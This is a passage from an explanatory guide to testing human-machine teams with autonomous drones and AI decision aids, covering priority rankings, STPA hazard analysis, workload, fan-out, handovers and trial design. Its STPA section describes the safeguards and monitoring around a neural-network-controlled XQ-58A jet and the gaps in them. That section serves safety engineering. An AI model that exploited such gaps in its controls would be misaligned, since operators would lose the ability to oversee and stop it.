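Schneider's statement of how to do the work consists of a ranked list of *quality goals* and a list of *constraints*. The machine can trade the goals, such as maximizing time over the target, against each other. Each constraint has a status. It is "normal" when it is not affecting the machine's behaviour, "enforced" when it is, and "overridden" when the operator has told the machine to ignore it. For example, an aircraft that must not descend below a minimum safe altitude needs an override to land.

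"Operate safely" does not work as a quality goal, because nobody would expect the machine to trade it away and it gives no guidance on what to do. Schneider replaces it with a constraint never to exceed critical thresholds and a goal of staying within the normal range. The machine may then approach a critical threshold, but not cross it, if something more important requires leaving the normal range.

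To find out how priorities behave in practice, Schneider had seven experienced drone operators from one squadron fly three simulated missions. Each mission began with surveillance or a similar task and developed into combat, with disruptions such as a generator failure or a lost aircraft. The simulation paused five to seven times per mission while the operators ranked nine quality goals. Schneider compared pairs of rankings with this formula, where *n* is the number of goals:

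divergence = 2 × (sum of the differences in rank) ÷ *n*² (or *n*² − 1 if *n* is odd)

Identical rankings score 0, the most different ones score 1, and two random rankings average about 0.67. With nine goals, swapping two adjacent goals gives 0.05, and swapping the top and bottom goals gives 0.4.

The operators' priorities changed a great deal. The largest difference between two of an operator's rankings in a mission was typically above 0.4. The priorities an operator writes down before a run can therefore be out of date halfway through, and testers should ask again when the situation changes.

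Operators also disagreed with each other. At 17 of the 19 pauses that Schneider analysed, their rankings were more alike than chance would produce, but at 12 of them the typical difference was still significantly above 0.4. After Schneider left out the operators who differed most, this was true of only four pauses. Removing the people who disagree is bound to improve agreement, so the figure of 12 better indicates whether a machine can safely assume the priorities of a "typical" operator. It may still overstate the disagreement, because Schneider told the operators to put irrelevant goals at the bottom in any order. If four of the nine goals are irrelevant, ordering them at random adds 0.125 to the difference on average.

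A rescue service could use the formula to detect a mismatch in priorities before the drone takes off. Suppose the operator's priorities are to keep clear of unstable walls, cover every room, finish quickly and save the battery, in that order. The drone's settings put speed first and leave the others in the same order. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the divergence is 2 × 4 ÷ 16 = 0.5. With these settings, the drone could interpret the command "search the east wing" correctly and still fly too close to the walls.

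A ranking does not show how much more one goal matters than another. The operator's list ranks keeping away from walls above speed, but it doesn't show whether the machine may pass half a metre closer to a wall to save ten minutes. For trade-offs like this, a constraint such as "stay three metres from any damaged wall" is easier to follow and to score.

### Finding dangerous actions before the test

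A test of forty orders can reveal only the failures that occur during it. Analysts can use *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to look for dangerous gaps before anyone runs a test. They list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the feedback each controller receives. For every control action by a person or software, they ask how it could be unsafe. They then work out what could lead a controller to take the unsafe action.

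There are four kinds of unsafe control action. The examples show how each could apply when a rescue drone's software or operator makes it hover:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command when it is needed | The drone flies on over a rescuer who is standing under loose masonry |
| The controller gives the command when it is dangerous | The drone hovers beside an unstable wall, and its downdraught loosens bricks |
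| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The drone releases a radio for the survivor before it has stopped moving |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The drone hovers until it has too little charge to return |

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) illustrates the last step with an uncrewed aircraft that aborts a landing when it has too little fuel to try again. Its software has no measurement of the crosswind on the ground, so it estimates the wind from how far the aircraft slips sideways at altitude. The estimate is too high for landing, and the software aborts at once. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable and therefore expects the aircraft to land. The operator could force a landing but sees no need to until it is too late. No part has broken, and the software's decision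 and the operator's expectation are both reasonable given the information available to each, but the gap arises because the software lacks that wind measurement.

The same presentation describes a real application of STPA. In July 2023 the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, under the control of neural networks that had learned to fly in simulation. Before the flight, after the required airworthiness and safety reviews, a team used STPA to examine whether the surrounding safeguards could cope with the AI, which they treated as a black box that could do anything at any time.

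Software capped each of the AI's commands but did not prevent dangerous combinations of commands that were each within limits, or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. Another safeguard switched the AI off if the aircraft went beyond certain speeds or altitudes, but the team could not easily change those bounds, so it could test the safeguard only by flying to the real limits. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the AI was doing, and the display could show "autonomy mode" when the AI was not in control. Confusion over who was flying could have been catastrophic, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*.

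According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the analysis uncovered 50 further safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that the earlier reviews had missed important problems. These counts do not show how many accidents the changes prevented, because STPA does not estimate the likelihood or severity of failures, and another team might have divided the same problems into 30 issues or 80. The guidebook also cautions that the quality of the results depends heavily on who takes part. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis and prefer to do it during design. The aircraft's design was already fixed by the time of the flight test, so the team had to solve some problems with extra procedures.

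The rescue service could use the results to choose orders for its trial. If the analysis shows that the drone might hover until its battery is too low, the testers can include an order likely to make it do so. They should score such orders separately, because deliberately difficult orders do not show how often gaps occur in ordinary work.

### Delegating to a machine with matching priorities

These measurements require someone to say what the machine should have done, but competent people disagree about some decisions, such as which of two casualties with similar injuries a medic should treat first. DARPA created its In the Moment programme for such cases. DARPA (2022) described a plan that included a numerical score for how closely an algorithm's decisions align with a particular person's. The score was meant to predict whether that person would trust the algorithm.

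Researchers first give people a series of dilemmas to measure their priorities, such as how much weight they give to a casualty's responsibility for what happened. They then set an AI to the same priorities. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a version in which a language model scores each option against these priorities and a separate statistical model makes the choice. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which the AI had to choose between treating a thief and a person who had tried to stop the thief. When set to give great weight to what people morally deserve, it first treated the person who had intervened.

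The programme's published results suggest that matching priorities raise trust, but not by much. In the pilot study *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), 263 civilians without medical training judged an AI's triage decisions. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI made the same choice as the participant. If half of the participants would otherwise have given a high rating, agreement would raise that share to about 65 per cent. Explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI, so they seemed to reinforce trust more than create it.

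*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports a study of 64 people from the US military, most of them combat medics. Each saw the decisions of several AI systems, some set to priorities like their own and some to very different ones. The alignment score correlated with trust at only about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. But when participants had to choose between an aligned AI and an unadjusted one, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. Both results can hold because a small difference in trust can settle a forced choice. Since participants had to pick one of the two, the 85 per cent figure doesn't show whether they would delegate to an AI at all.

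*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a statement from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes similar trials with British medics in October 2025. The researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure the medics' priorities, including whether they would treat a victim before an injured attacker, whether they would favour someone from a similar military background, and how they weighed the length and quality of a casualty's future life. The medics then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched their own or did not, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI.

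Dstl said it expected the trials, held at Colchester and Brize Norton, to help answer questions about AI and trust. It gave no results, and analysis was still under way when the UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* appeared. Hiding the AI from the medics prevents their general opinions of AI from affecting their answers, but it also means the trials cannot show whether medics would delegate to a decision-maker they know to be a machine.

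Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that people may not want to delegate even to an AI that shares their values. They measured the values of 121 people and showed each person three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured but gave reasons the person cared less about. The second reasoned from the person's main value but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person in both its reasons and its recommendation. When choosing whom to ask for advice, people picked the second adviser most often (40 per cent of choices).

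Their preferences changed when the researchers asked about using the same advisers for new tasks. More people chose the adviser that matched on both, and more chose no adviser. The share who chose none was 12 per cent when the AI would only be consulted and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, and a questionnaire determined which option each person's values "favoured", so some people may have preferred the other option all along. Even so, the increase suggests that testers should ask about permission to act separately from agreement.

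In the Moment has moved to cybersecurity in its second phase. Kitware says that DARPA aims to raise the share of decisions that people delegate to the AI from 60 to 85 per cent. This is a questionable target on its own, since people may delegate more either because the AI suits them better or because they trust it too much. The person's priorities may also be wrong. The first Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. An AI that copied a medic's preference for soldiers from the medic's own unit could match the medic's intent exactly and still break this rule.

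## Measuring workload, communication and handovers

Catching a drone's mistake takes attention, and a busy operator may have none to spare. Testers therefore need to know how hard operators are working, whether the right information reaches them, and how well they take control when the drone can't continue.

### Too much work and too little

People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two drones need help, one has to wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Overloaded operators may also fail to notice that a second drone needs help.

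Too little work can have the same effect, because bored or complacent operators stop looking for problems, as Patriot crews did. The lowest workload is therefore not always best. A busy half-hour trial will not show how operators perform five hours into a quiet shift.

Workload also depends on what came just before. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. They tended to rate the work as harder when the swarm had just shrunk by two drones than when it had stayed the same size, and as equally hard or easier when it had just grown by two. These differences were modest and disappeared after larger changes in swarm size. A workload rating taken just after a busy spell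 may therefore partly reflect that spell.

### Ratings, secondary tasks and reaction times

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance (where a high number means poor performance), effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the items in all 15 possible pairs and choose which one in each pair contributed more to their workload. Each item's weight is the number of times they chose it.

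Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which can change the result a great deal. Here is one operator's invented score:

| | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The simple average is 55, and the weighted average is 73. Testers should choose one method before the trial and also publish the six ratings, because the remedy may depend on the problem, such as fewer drones for time pressure or a better screen for frustration.

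Operators complete NASA-TLX from memory, so it can miss a short period of overload. A *secondary task* measures spare attention during the work. Suppose an operator solves 40 sums in ten minutes with nothing else to do, but only 28 while supervising a drone. The 30 per cent drop is a rough measure of how much attention the drone takes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, recommend secondary tasks mainly for comparing designs, because nobody can directly observe when a person is free.

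Reaction-time tests work in a similar way. The operator presses a button whenever a small light comes on or a device on the skin vibrates, and slower or missed responses suggest a heavier load. Both methods add to the operator's work, and some people will neglect the drone to do well on the sums. Testers should check that performance on the main task does not drop, or use a secondary task that is already part of the job, such as answering routine radio calls.

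### The dispute over pilot rating scales

Test pilots have long used rating scales based on a short series of yes-or-no questions. The Cooper-Harper scale, from 1969, rates how easily and precisely a pilot can fly an aircraft. The pilot decides whether the aircraft is controllable, whether adequate performance is possible with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory as it is. The answers lead to a number from 1 (excellent) to 10 (the pilot will lose control at some point). The Bedford scale uses the same format for workload, from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (the pilot abandons tasks). The numbers give only an order, so an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4.

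In Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), Joslin, a former military and civil test pilot, points out that these scales rate the pilot and the aircraft together, so a rating reflects the pilot's skill, alertness and judgment as well as the machine. This matters when AI is meant to take over some of the pilot's work, because a good pilot can make up for poor software. Joslin adds that nobody has yet developed a scale for testing aircraft with AI.

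Rating the two together is a fault only if the claim being tested is about the machine. A rescue service that wants to know whether its operators can cope with a drone needs a joint rating. However, such a rating does not show why the work was hard. The *Comeau-Duggan Pilot Workload Index* is meant to show this by having pilots use a flowchart and a set of suffixes to record which factors contributed to their workload. Its developers compared it with the Bedford scale and NASA-TLX in simulator trials at the University of Liverpool and in real flights in Canada.

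Joslin proposes a different measure, the Pilot Intervention Rating Scale, which rates each occasion when the pilot has to interrupt or override the automation, or do something it has ignored:

| Rating | Procedure the pilot used | What the intervention avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Normal | Inconvenience |
| 3 or 4 | Abnormal | Minor damage or injury |
| 5 or 6 | Emergency | Major damage, serious injury or death |

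Odd numbers are for existing procedures, and even numbers are for procedures the pilot adapted or invented. A 6 therefore indicates a dangerous situation with no written instructions.

So far, Joslin has tried the scale on voluntary safety reports, not on flight tests of AI. The talk *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale* describes a keyword search that found 139 reports, some of them irrelevant. In one relevant report, the flight guidance showed the aircraft on course when it was about to miss the runway, and the pilot's correction was rated 5. Nobody had verified the reports, and none was about AI.

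The scale could help developers decide which problems to fix first, but its ratings depend on the pilot as well as the machine. A nervous pilot will intervene more often than a calm one, and a pilot who overlooks a problem will produce no rating. Joslin accepts that testers must check whether each intervention was appropriate. They should also search the flight records for times when the pilot should have intervened but didn't.

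### How many machines one person can run

The number of machines that one person can run effectively is called *fan-out*. To estimate it, testers measure the *neglect time*, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and the *interaction time*, which is how long it takes to serve the machine when it needs help:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

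If a drone can search alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time, fan-out is (60 + 20) ÷ 20 = 4. While the first drone works alone, the operator has exactly enough time to serve the other three.

With four drones, however, the operator is busy every second, because each drone takes 25 per cent of the operator's time (20 of every 80 seconds). The operator could handle only two drones while staying below the 70 per cent threshold.

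The formula also assumes that the drones take turns. If requests come at random, some will overlap. A standard queueing model in which both times vary randomly around 60 and 20 seconds puts the average wait at about 21 seconds per request with four drones. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The estimate then falls from 4 to about 2.5 (60 ÷ 41 + 1). Switching between drones also takes time, because the operator has to work out where the next drone is and what it was doing. If this adds 5 seconds to each interaction, fan-out falls from 4 to 3.4 even without a queue.

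In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to attack targets on a schedule. Including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention, compared with 35 seconds in queues. One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

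These were changes in an estimate, however, and the experiment never varied the number of aircraft. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, did vary it. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze, and had eight minutes to get the objects and the robots out. The first three columns of times are the averages that the researchers measured, in seconds, and the last two apply the formulas to them:

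| Robots | Interaction | Neglect | Waiting | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

With eight robots, each robot spent about half its time waiting. The number of objects collected stopped rising at six robots, and teams of six or eight left more robots behind in the maze than smaller teams. Crandall and Cummings conclude that the best number of robots was between four and six.

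Neither formula predicted this reliably. The first gave a different answer for each team size, because people with only two robots stepped in before they had to, which shortened the measured neglect time. The second gave consistent answers, but they were much too low. Testers can use the formulas to choose which team sizes to try, but they still have to run trials to see where performance stops improving. They also need to check the mission results, because making a drone fly more slowly can lengthen its neglect time without improving those results.

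The number of robots at which performance stops improving depends on the task. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, people who both explored and looked for victims did better with eight robots than with four, but worse with twelve. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Performance was significantly worse in the high-workload missions, but these had about twice the search area as well as twice as many drones, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the extra drones.

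One person can control far more machines by directing them as a group. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes military field trials in which a single commander completed missions with 100 air and ground robots by choosing from a set of group manoeuvres, although the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. According to IEEE Spectrum, overload came most often from creating several new tactics or checking which vehicles were available. Testers of such a system should therefore count the decisions the commander makes as well as the number of robots.

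### When every machine needs help at once

Average workload is a poor guide to emergencies. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator helping ten learning robots would be busy for only 8.5 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive together. If smoke blinds all four rescue drones at once and each needs 20 seconds of help, the last one waits a minute.

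Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this problem in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion.

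Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio is possible because the workers answer questions and do not watch the cars continuously. A test of such a system needs at least one run in which a single cause makes many machines ask for help at the same time.

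### Counting messages, delays and errors

The synthetic-teammate experiments counted how often crew members offered information and how often they had to ask for it. Testers can use these counts to calculate the ratio of offers to requests. If a drone sends 24 facts unprompted during a search and the operator has to ask for eight more, the ratio is 3 to 1, which suggests that the drone usually sends what the operator needs without being asked. But if 15 of the 24 messages only repeat the battery level, just nine are useful, and the ratio is close to 1 to 1. Testers should therefore list beforehand what the operator needs to know and when, then count only messages that supply it.

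Waymo gives the typical one-way delay between a car and a remote worker as 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. These figures exclude the time a request waits in a queue and the time the worker takes to answer, which caused the trouble during the power cut. Testers should time the whole exchange, from the event to the moment when someone acts on the message.

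Reports of communication delays should include the slowest cases as well as the average. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven self-driving vehicle companies, found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500 milliseconds. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a safe limit for remote advice. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders cannot calculate how much work the remote staff do.

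A prompt answer can still be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a driverless car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car acted on that answer, driving past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

Testers can find such errors by comparing each message with ground truth and with what the receiver did next. They should count missing, false, outdated and misunderstood messages separately. In a simulator, they can also plant wrong answers to see how often the machine rejects them. According to the Markey report, every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and a test like this could check that claim.

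### Measuring a handover

In a handover, control passes from the machine to the person or back again. Suppose the drone's camera is failing in smoke, and the drone warns the operator 15 seconds before it will reach a damaged wall. Testers can record four things:

- **Warning time** is the 15 seconds between the warning and the moment when the drone would hit the wall.
- **Time to regain control** runs from the warning until the drone is flying safely under the operator's command. If the operator touches the controls after 3 seconds but steadies the drone only after 11, the answer is 11, which leaves 4 seconds to spare.
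- **Quality of the first actions** includes wrong or reversed commands, how sharply the drone swerves and how close it comes to the wall.
- **Awareness at takeover** is what the operator knows when control changes hands. In separate runs, testers can freeze the simulation at that moment and ask where the drone is, what is near it and why it gave up control.

Testers need to measure the quality of a takeover as well as its speed. In a driving-simulator experiment from 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally handled the takeover worse, so measuring only reaction time would have made the shorter warning look better.

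Averages can hide dangerous differences between people. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton at the University of Southampton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at motorway speed and take control when prompted, in non-emergency situations. Each person did this both while watching the road and while reading a magazine, so differences between the drivers could not explain the effect of reading.

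| | Median time to take control | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 4.6 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 25.8 seconds |
| Reading | 6.1 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 21.0 seconds |

Reading added only 1.5 seconds to the median, but a designer who allowed the typical 6 seconds would have given about half of the readers too little time. The slowest reader took 21 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 650 metres. Drivers would probably have hurried more in an emergency, so these times apply better to planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, than to sudden ones.

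All of these handovers began with a warning. If the drone does not detect that its camera is failing, the operator gets no warning, and testers should start timing when the problem first becomes visible on the screen. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, failing to notice a problem added far more delay than queueing did, so a trial with only announced handovers would probably make operators look much quicker than they are. Testers should also place some unannounced failures late in a long, quiet run, when operators are most likely to have stopped looking.

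## Designing the experiment

How quickly an operator notices an unannounced failure depends on how often the drone fails, how busy the operator is and how long the two have worked together. Testers set these conditions when they design a trial. They also decide who takes part and how many people they need, and later analysis can rarely make up for a bad choice.

### What to vary, hold and record

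A *factor* is something testers vary on purpose, and a *response* is something they measure. Four factors matter most in the drone trial: the detector's reliability (how often its advice is right), the difficulty of the images, the workload (how many images an operator must judge per minute) and the operator's experience. The claims under test determine the responses, such as the percentage of images that operators judge correctly.

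Testers can randomly assign operators to a reliable detector, hard images or a fast pace, but they cannot assign experience. If veterans do better than novices, it may be because they have had more practice or because weaker operators have left the job.

Smoke makes the images harder for both the detector and the operator. If testers add smoke to make the detector unreliable, they will not know whether scores fell because the advice was worse or because the images were harder. To test reliability, they should keep the images the same and change only the detector's advice. Varying difficulty separately is also useful, because earlier studies disagree about whether automation helps people with hard tasks, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* points out.

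Everything else should stay the same across conditions where possible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving people without AI the same screen with the AI features switched off, so that a better layout does not look like a benefit of the AI. The machine may also change during the trial. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of how AI affects human performance. One of them, while planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a public model started refusing more requests after an update. In a three-month trial, such an update could give early and late participants different machines without anyone knowing, so the rescue service should freeze the detector's version.

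Testers should record whatever they cannot hold constant, such as the time of day, each operator's previous use of AI, and how well each operator judges images before the trial.

### A small factorial design

A *factorial design* tests every combination of the factors' levels. Suppose the testers choose two levels of reliability and two of workload, which makes four conditions. The invented results below show the percentage of images that operators judged correctly with the detector's advice:

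| | One image every 30 seconds | One image every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right on 85% of images | 86 | 82 |
| Detector right on 70% of images | 80 | 66 |

With the less reliable detector, operators score 6 points lower at the slow pace (86 − 80) and 16 points lower at the fast pace (82 − 66). The average drop of 11 points doesn't match the drop at either pace. Factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the level of another, and the size of this interaction is 10 points (16 − 6).

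The interaction probably means that operators can make up for many of the detector's mistakes only when they have enough time. With either version of the detector, they score higher than the detector alone at the slow pace and lower at the fast pace. A rescue service that saw these results might limit the number of images per operator before paying for a better detector.

Testers who changed one factor at a time would miss this interaction. Starting from a score of 86, they would find that the worse detector lowers the score by 6 points and the faster pace lowers it by 4. They would then predict a score of 76 with both changes, but the actual score is 66.

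*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* gives some reason to expect such an interaction. It suggests that busy operators may stop tracking the automation's performance and rely on their earlier judgment of it. This is a conjecture, because participants in that study had only one task. A trial could test it by changing the detector's reliability halfway through and checking whether operators at the fast pace take longer to adjust.

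Factors do not always interact. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people worked with automation that varied in reliability and in how fully it explained its advice. Fuller explanations cut the time people took to reach correct decisions by about 25 per cent, and higher reliability cut it by about 17 per cent, with no significant interaction. Only reliability affected trust, and only fuller explanations significantly reduced workload, so a trial that measured just one response would have missed some of these effects.

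Failing to find an interaction is weak evidence that none exists, however, because interactions are hard to detect. Suppose the testers divide 80 operators equally among the four conditions. The overall effect of reliability is the difference between two averages of 40 operators each. The interaction is a difference between two differences, calculated from four averages of only 20 operators each, so its margin of error is twice as large. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of operators, the testers would need four times as many operators to detect an interaction the same size as the overall effect.

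### The same people or separate groups

Testers can put every operator through all the conditions (a *within-person* design) or give each condition its own operators (a *between-group* design). A within-person design needs far fewer people because it compares each operator with themselves, so differences in ability between operators do not skew the comparison between conditions. But one condition can affect the next, because operators learn, get tired, and may carry over distrust from a detector that failed.

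The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, which means varying the order so that each condition comes early as often as it comes late. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) did this with programmers who completed two tasks, one with AI and one without. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four sequences:

| Sequence | First session | Second session |
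|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task A with AI | Task B without AI |
| 2 | Task B with AI | Task A without AI |
| 3 | Task A without AI | Task B with AI |
| 4 | Task B without AI | Task A with AI |

If practice raises everyone's score by 4 points in the second session, the average score in each condition rises by 2 points and the difference between them stays the same. An easier task does not favour either condition, because equal numbers of people do it with and without AI.

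Counterbalancing fails when the effect of going from condition A to condition B differs from the effect of going from B to A. Suppose operators who start with the poor detector learn to distrust it and then reject good advice from the better one, so their score with the better detector falls from 86 to 80. Operators who start with the better detector are unaffected and score 86 with it. Both groups score 80 with the poor detector. With equal numbers of operators in each order, the average for the better detector is 83 ((86 + 80) ÷ 2), and the difference between the detectors appears to be 3 points instead of 6.

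Testers can look for this problem by comparing only the first sessions, where nothing has carried over. Here they would find the full 6 points. But this discards half of the data and turns the trial into a between-group design with too few people. A rest between sessions may remove tiredness but probably not distrust.

Combining the two designs is often better. The testers could give each operator only one version of the detector, since trust in one version is likely to carry over to the other, and have every operator work at both paces. They should also group similar work together. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers finished both reviews of one size of code before moving to another size, because constant switching could have raised the mental load the researchers wanted to measure.

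Some researchers prefer a fixed order. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), an experiment on negotiating with an AI, balanced the order in which people faced one, three, five or seven issues, but argued that a fixed order was more rigorous for its research question. A fixed order can make sense when people cannot unlearn something, such as a strategy they learned from a new display. But any improvement from practice then looks like a benefit of whatever came second, so separate groups would be safer for the rescue service.

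### How many operators

The number of people a trial needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, how much scores vary and the *power*, which is the chance that the trial will detect a difference of that size if it exists. Many researchers aim for 80 per cent power and accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For these values, the approximate numbers are:

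- each person does both conditions: people = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ difference to detect)²
- separate groups: people per group = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation of the scores ÷ difference to detect)²

The number 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

Suppose the rescue service wants to detect a 5-point improvement. If each operator works with and without the detector, and the improvement varies between operators with a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula gives 7.85 × (10 ÷ 5)², or about 31 operators. A correction for small samples raises this to about 34. If the service uses separate groups and scores vary with a standard deviation of 12 points, it needs 2 × 7.85 × (12 ÷ 5)², or about 91 operators per group, for a total of 182.

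The saving depends on how strongly each operator's two scores are correlated. Standard deviations of 12 for the scores and 10 for the differences imply a correlation of about 0.65. If the two scores were uncorrelated, the within-person design would need about 91 operators in total, which is still half as many as a design with separate groups, because each person supplies two scores.

Twelve operators are too few to detect a 5-point improvement reliably. Even a within-person design would have only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting it, and the improvement would have to be about 9 points to raise that chance to 80 per cent. Small trials are common in this field. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) calculated afterwards that 25 participants gave it only a 41 per cent chance of clearly supporting one of its hypotheses. It is better to calculate this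 chance, known as power, before the trial, because power calculated from a trial's own results adds little information to them.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter limit on false alarms for new claims about the effects of AI, 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The within-person trial would then need about 58 operators. This limit suits a claim that will influence policy, but it seems excessive for a rescue service choosing between two screen layouts, because the service can easily reverse its choice.

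*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) disputes the emphasis on power, arguing that such studies should aim to describe how AI changes what people do rather than test statistically whether it helps. For example, its volunteers became confused when the AI gave them false details about the laboratory equipment, and a handful of people is enough to discover a problem like that. But the rescue service's claim is about how many images operators judge correctly, and description alone cannot establish a 5-point difference. Researchers who run a small trial can still follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, and state what the trial did and did not have the power to show.

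### Why 1,200 decisions count as about 110

In the original drone trial, 12 operators judged 100 images each and got 83 per cent right. The 1,200 decisions are not independent, because careful operators tend to be right more often than careless ones. The margin of error is therefore larger than the 2 points or so it would be if they were independent. After seeing 50 of an operator's decisions, testers learn much less from that operator's next 50 than from 50 by someone new.

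The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people, from 0 (operators do not differ) to 1 (each operator is always right or always wrong). The number of independent decisions that would carry the same information is:

effective number = decisions ÷ [1 + (decisions per person − 1) × intraclass correlation]

With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,200 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 110. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 110), or about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 90 per cent.

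At 83 per cent accuracy, a correlation of 0.1 means that operators' underlying scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is a large difference between colleagues.

Adding operators would help much more than adding images. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, 12 operators can never supply more information than 120 independent decisions, however many images they judge. If 24 operators judged 50 images each, the total would still be 1,200 decisions, but the effective number would rise to about 203 and the margin would fall to about 5 points.

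Images cause the same problem. If a shadow hides a survivor so well that all 12 operators miss them, the testers have found one hard image and not 12 separate mistakes. A *mixed-effects model* deals with both kinds of similarity by estimating the effects of the conditions together with the differences between operators and between images. For the factorial trial it might be:

log odds of a correct answer = average + effect of reliability + effect of pace + interaction + this operator's difference from the average + this image's difference from the average

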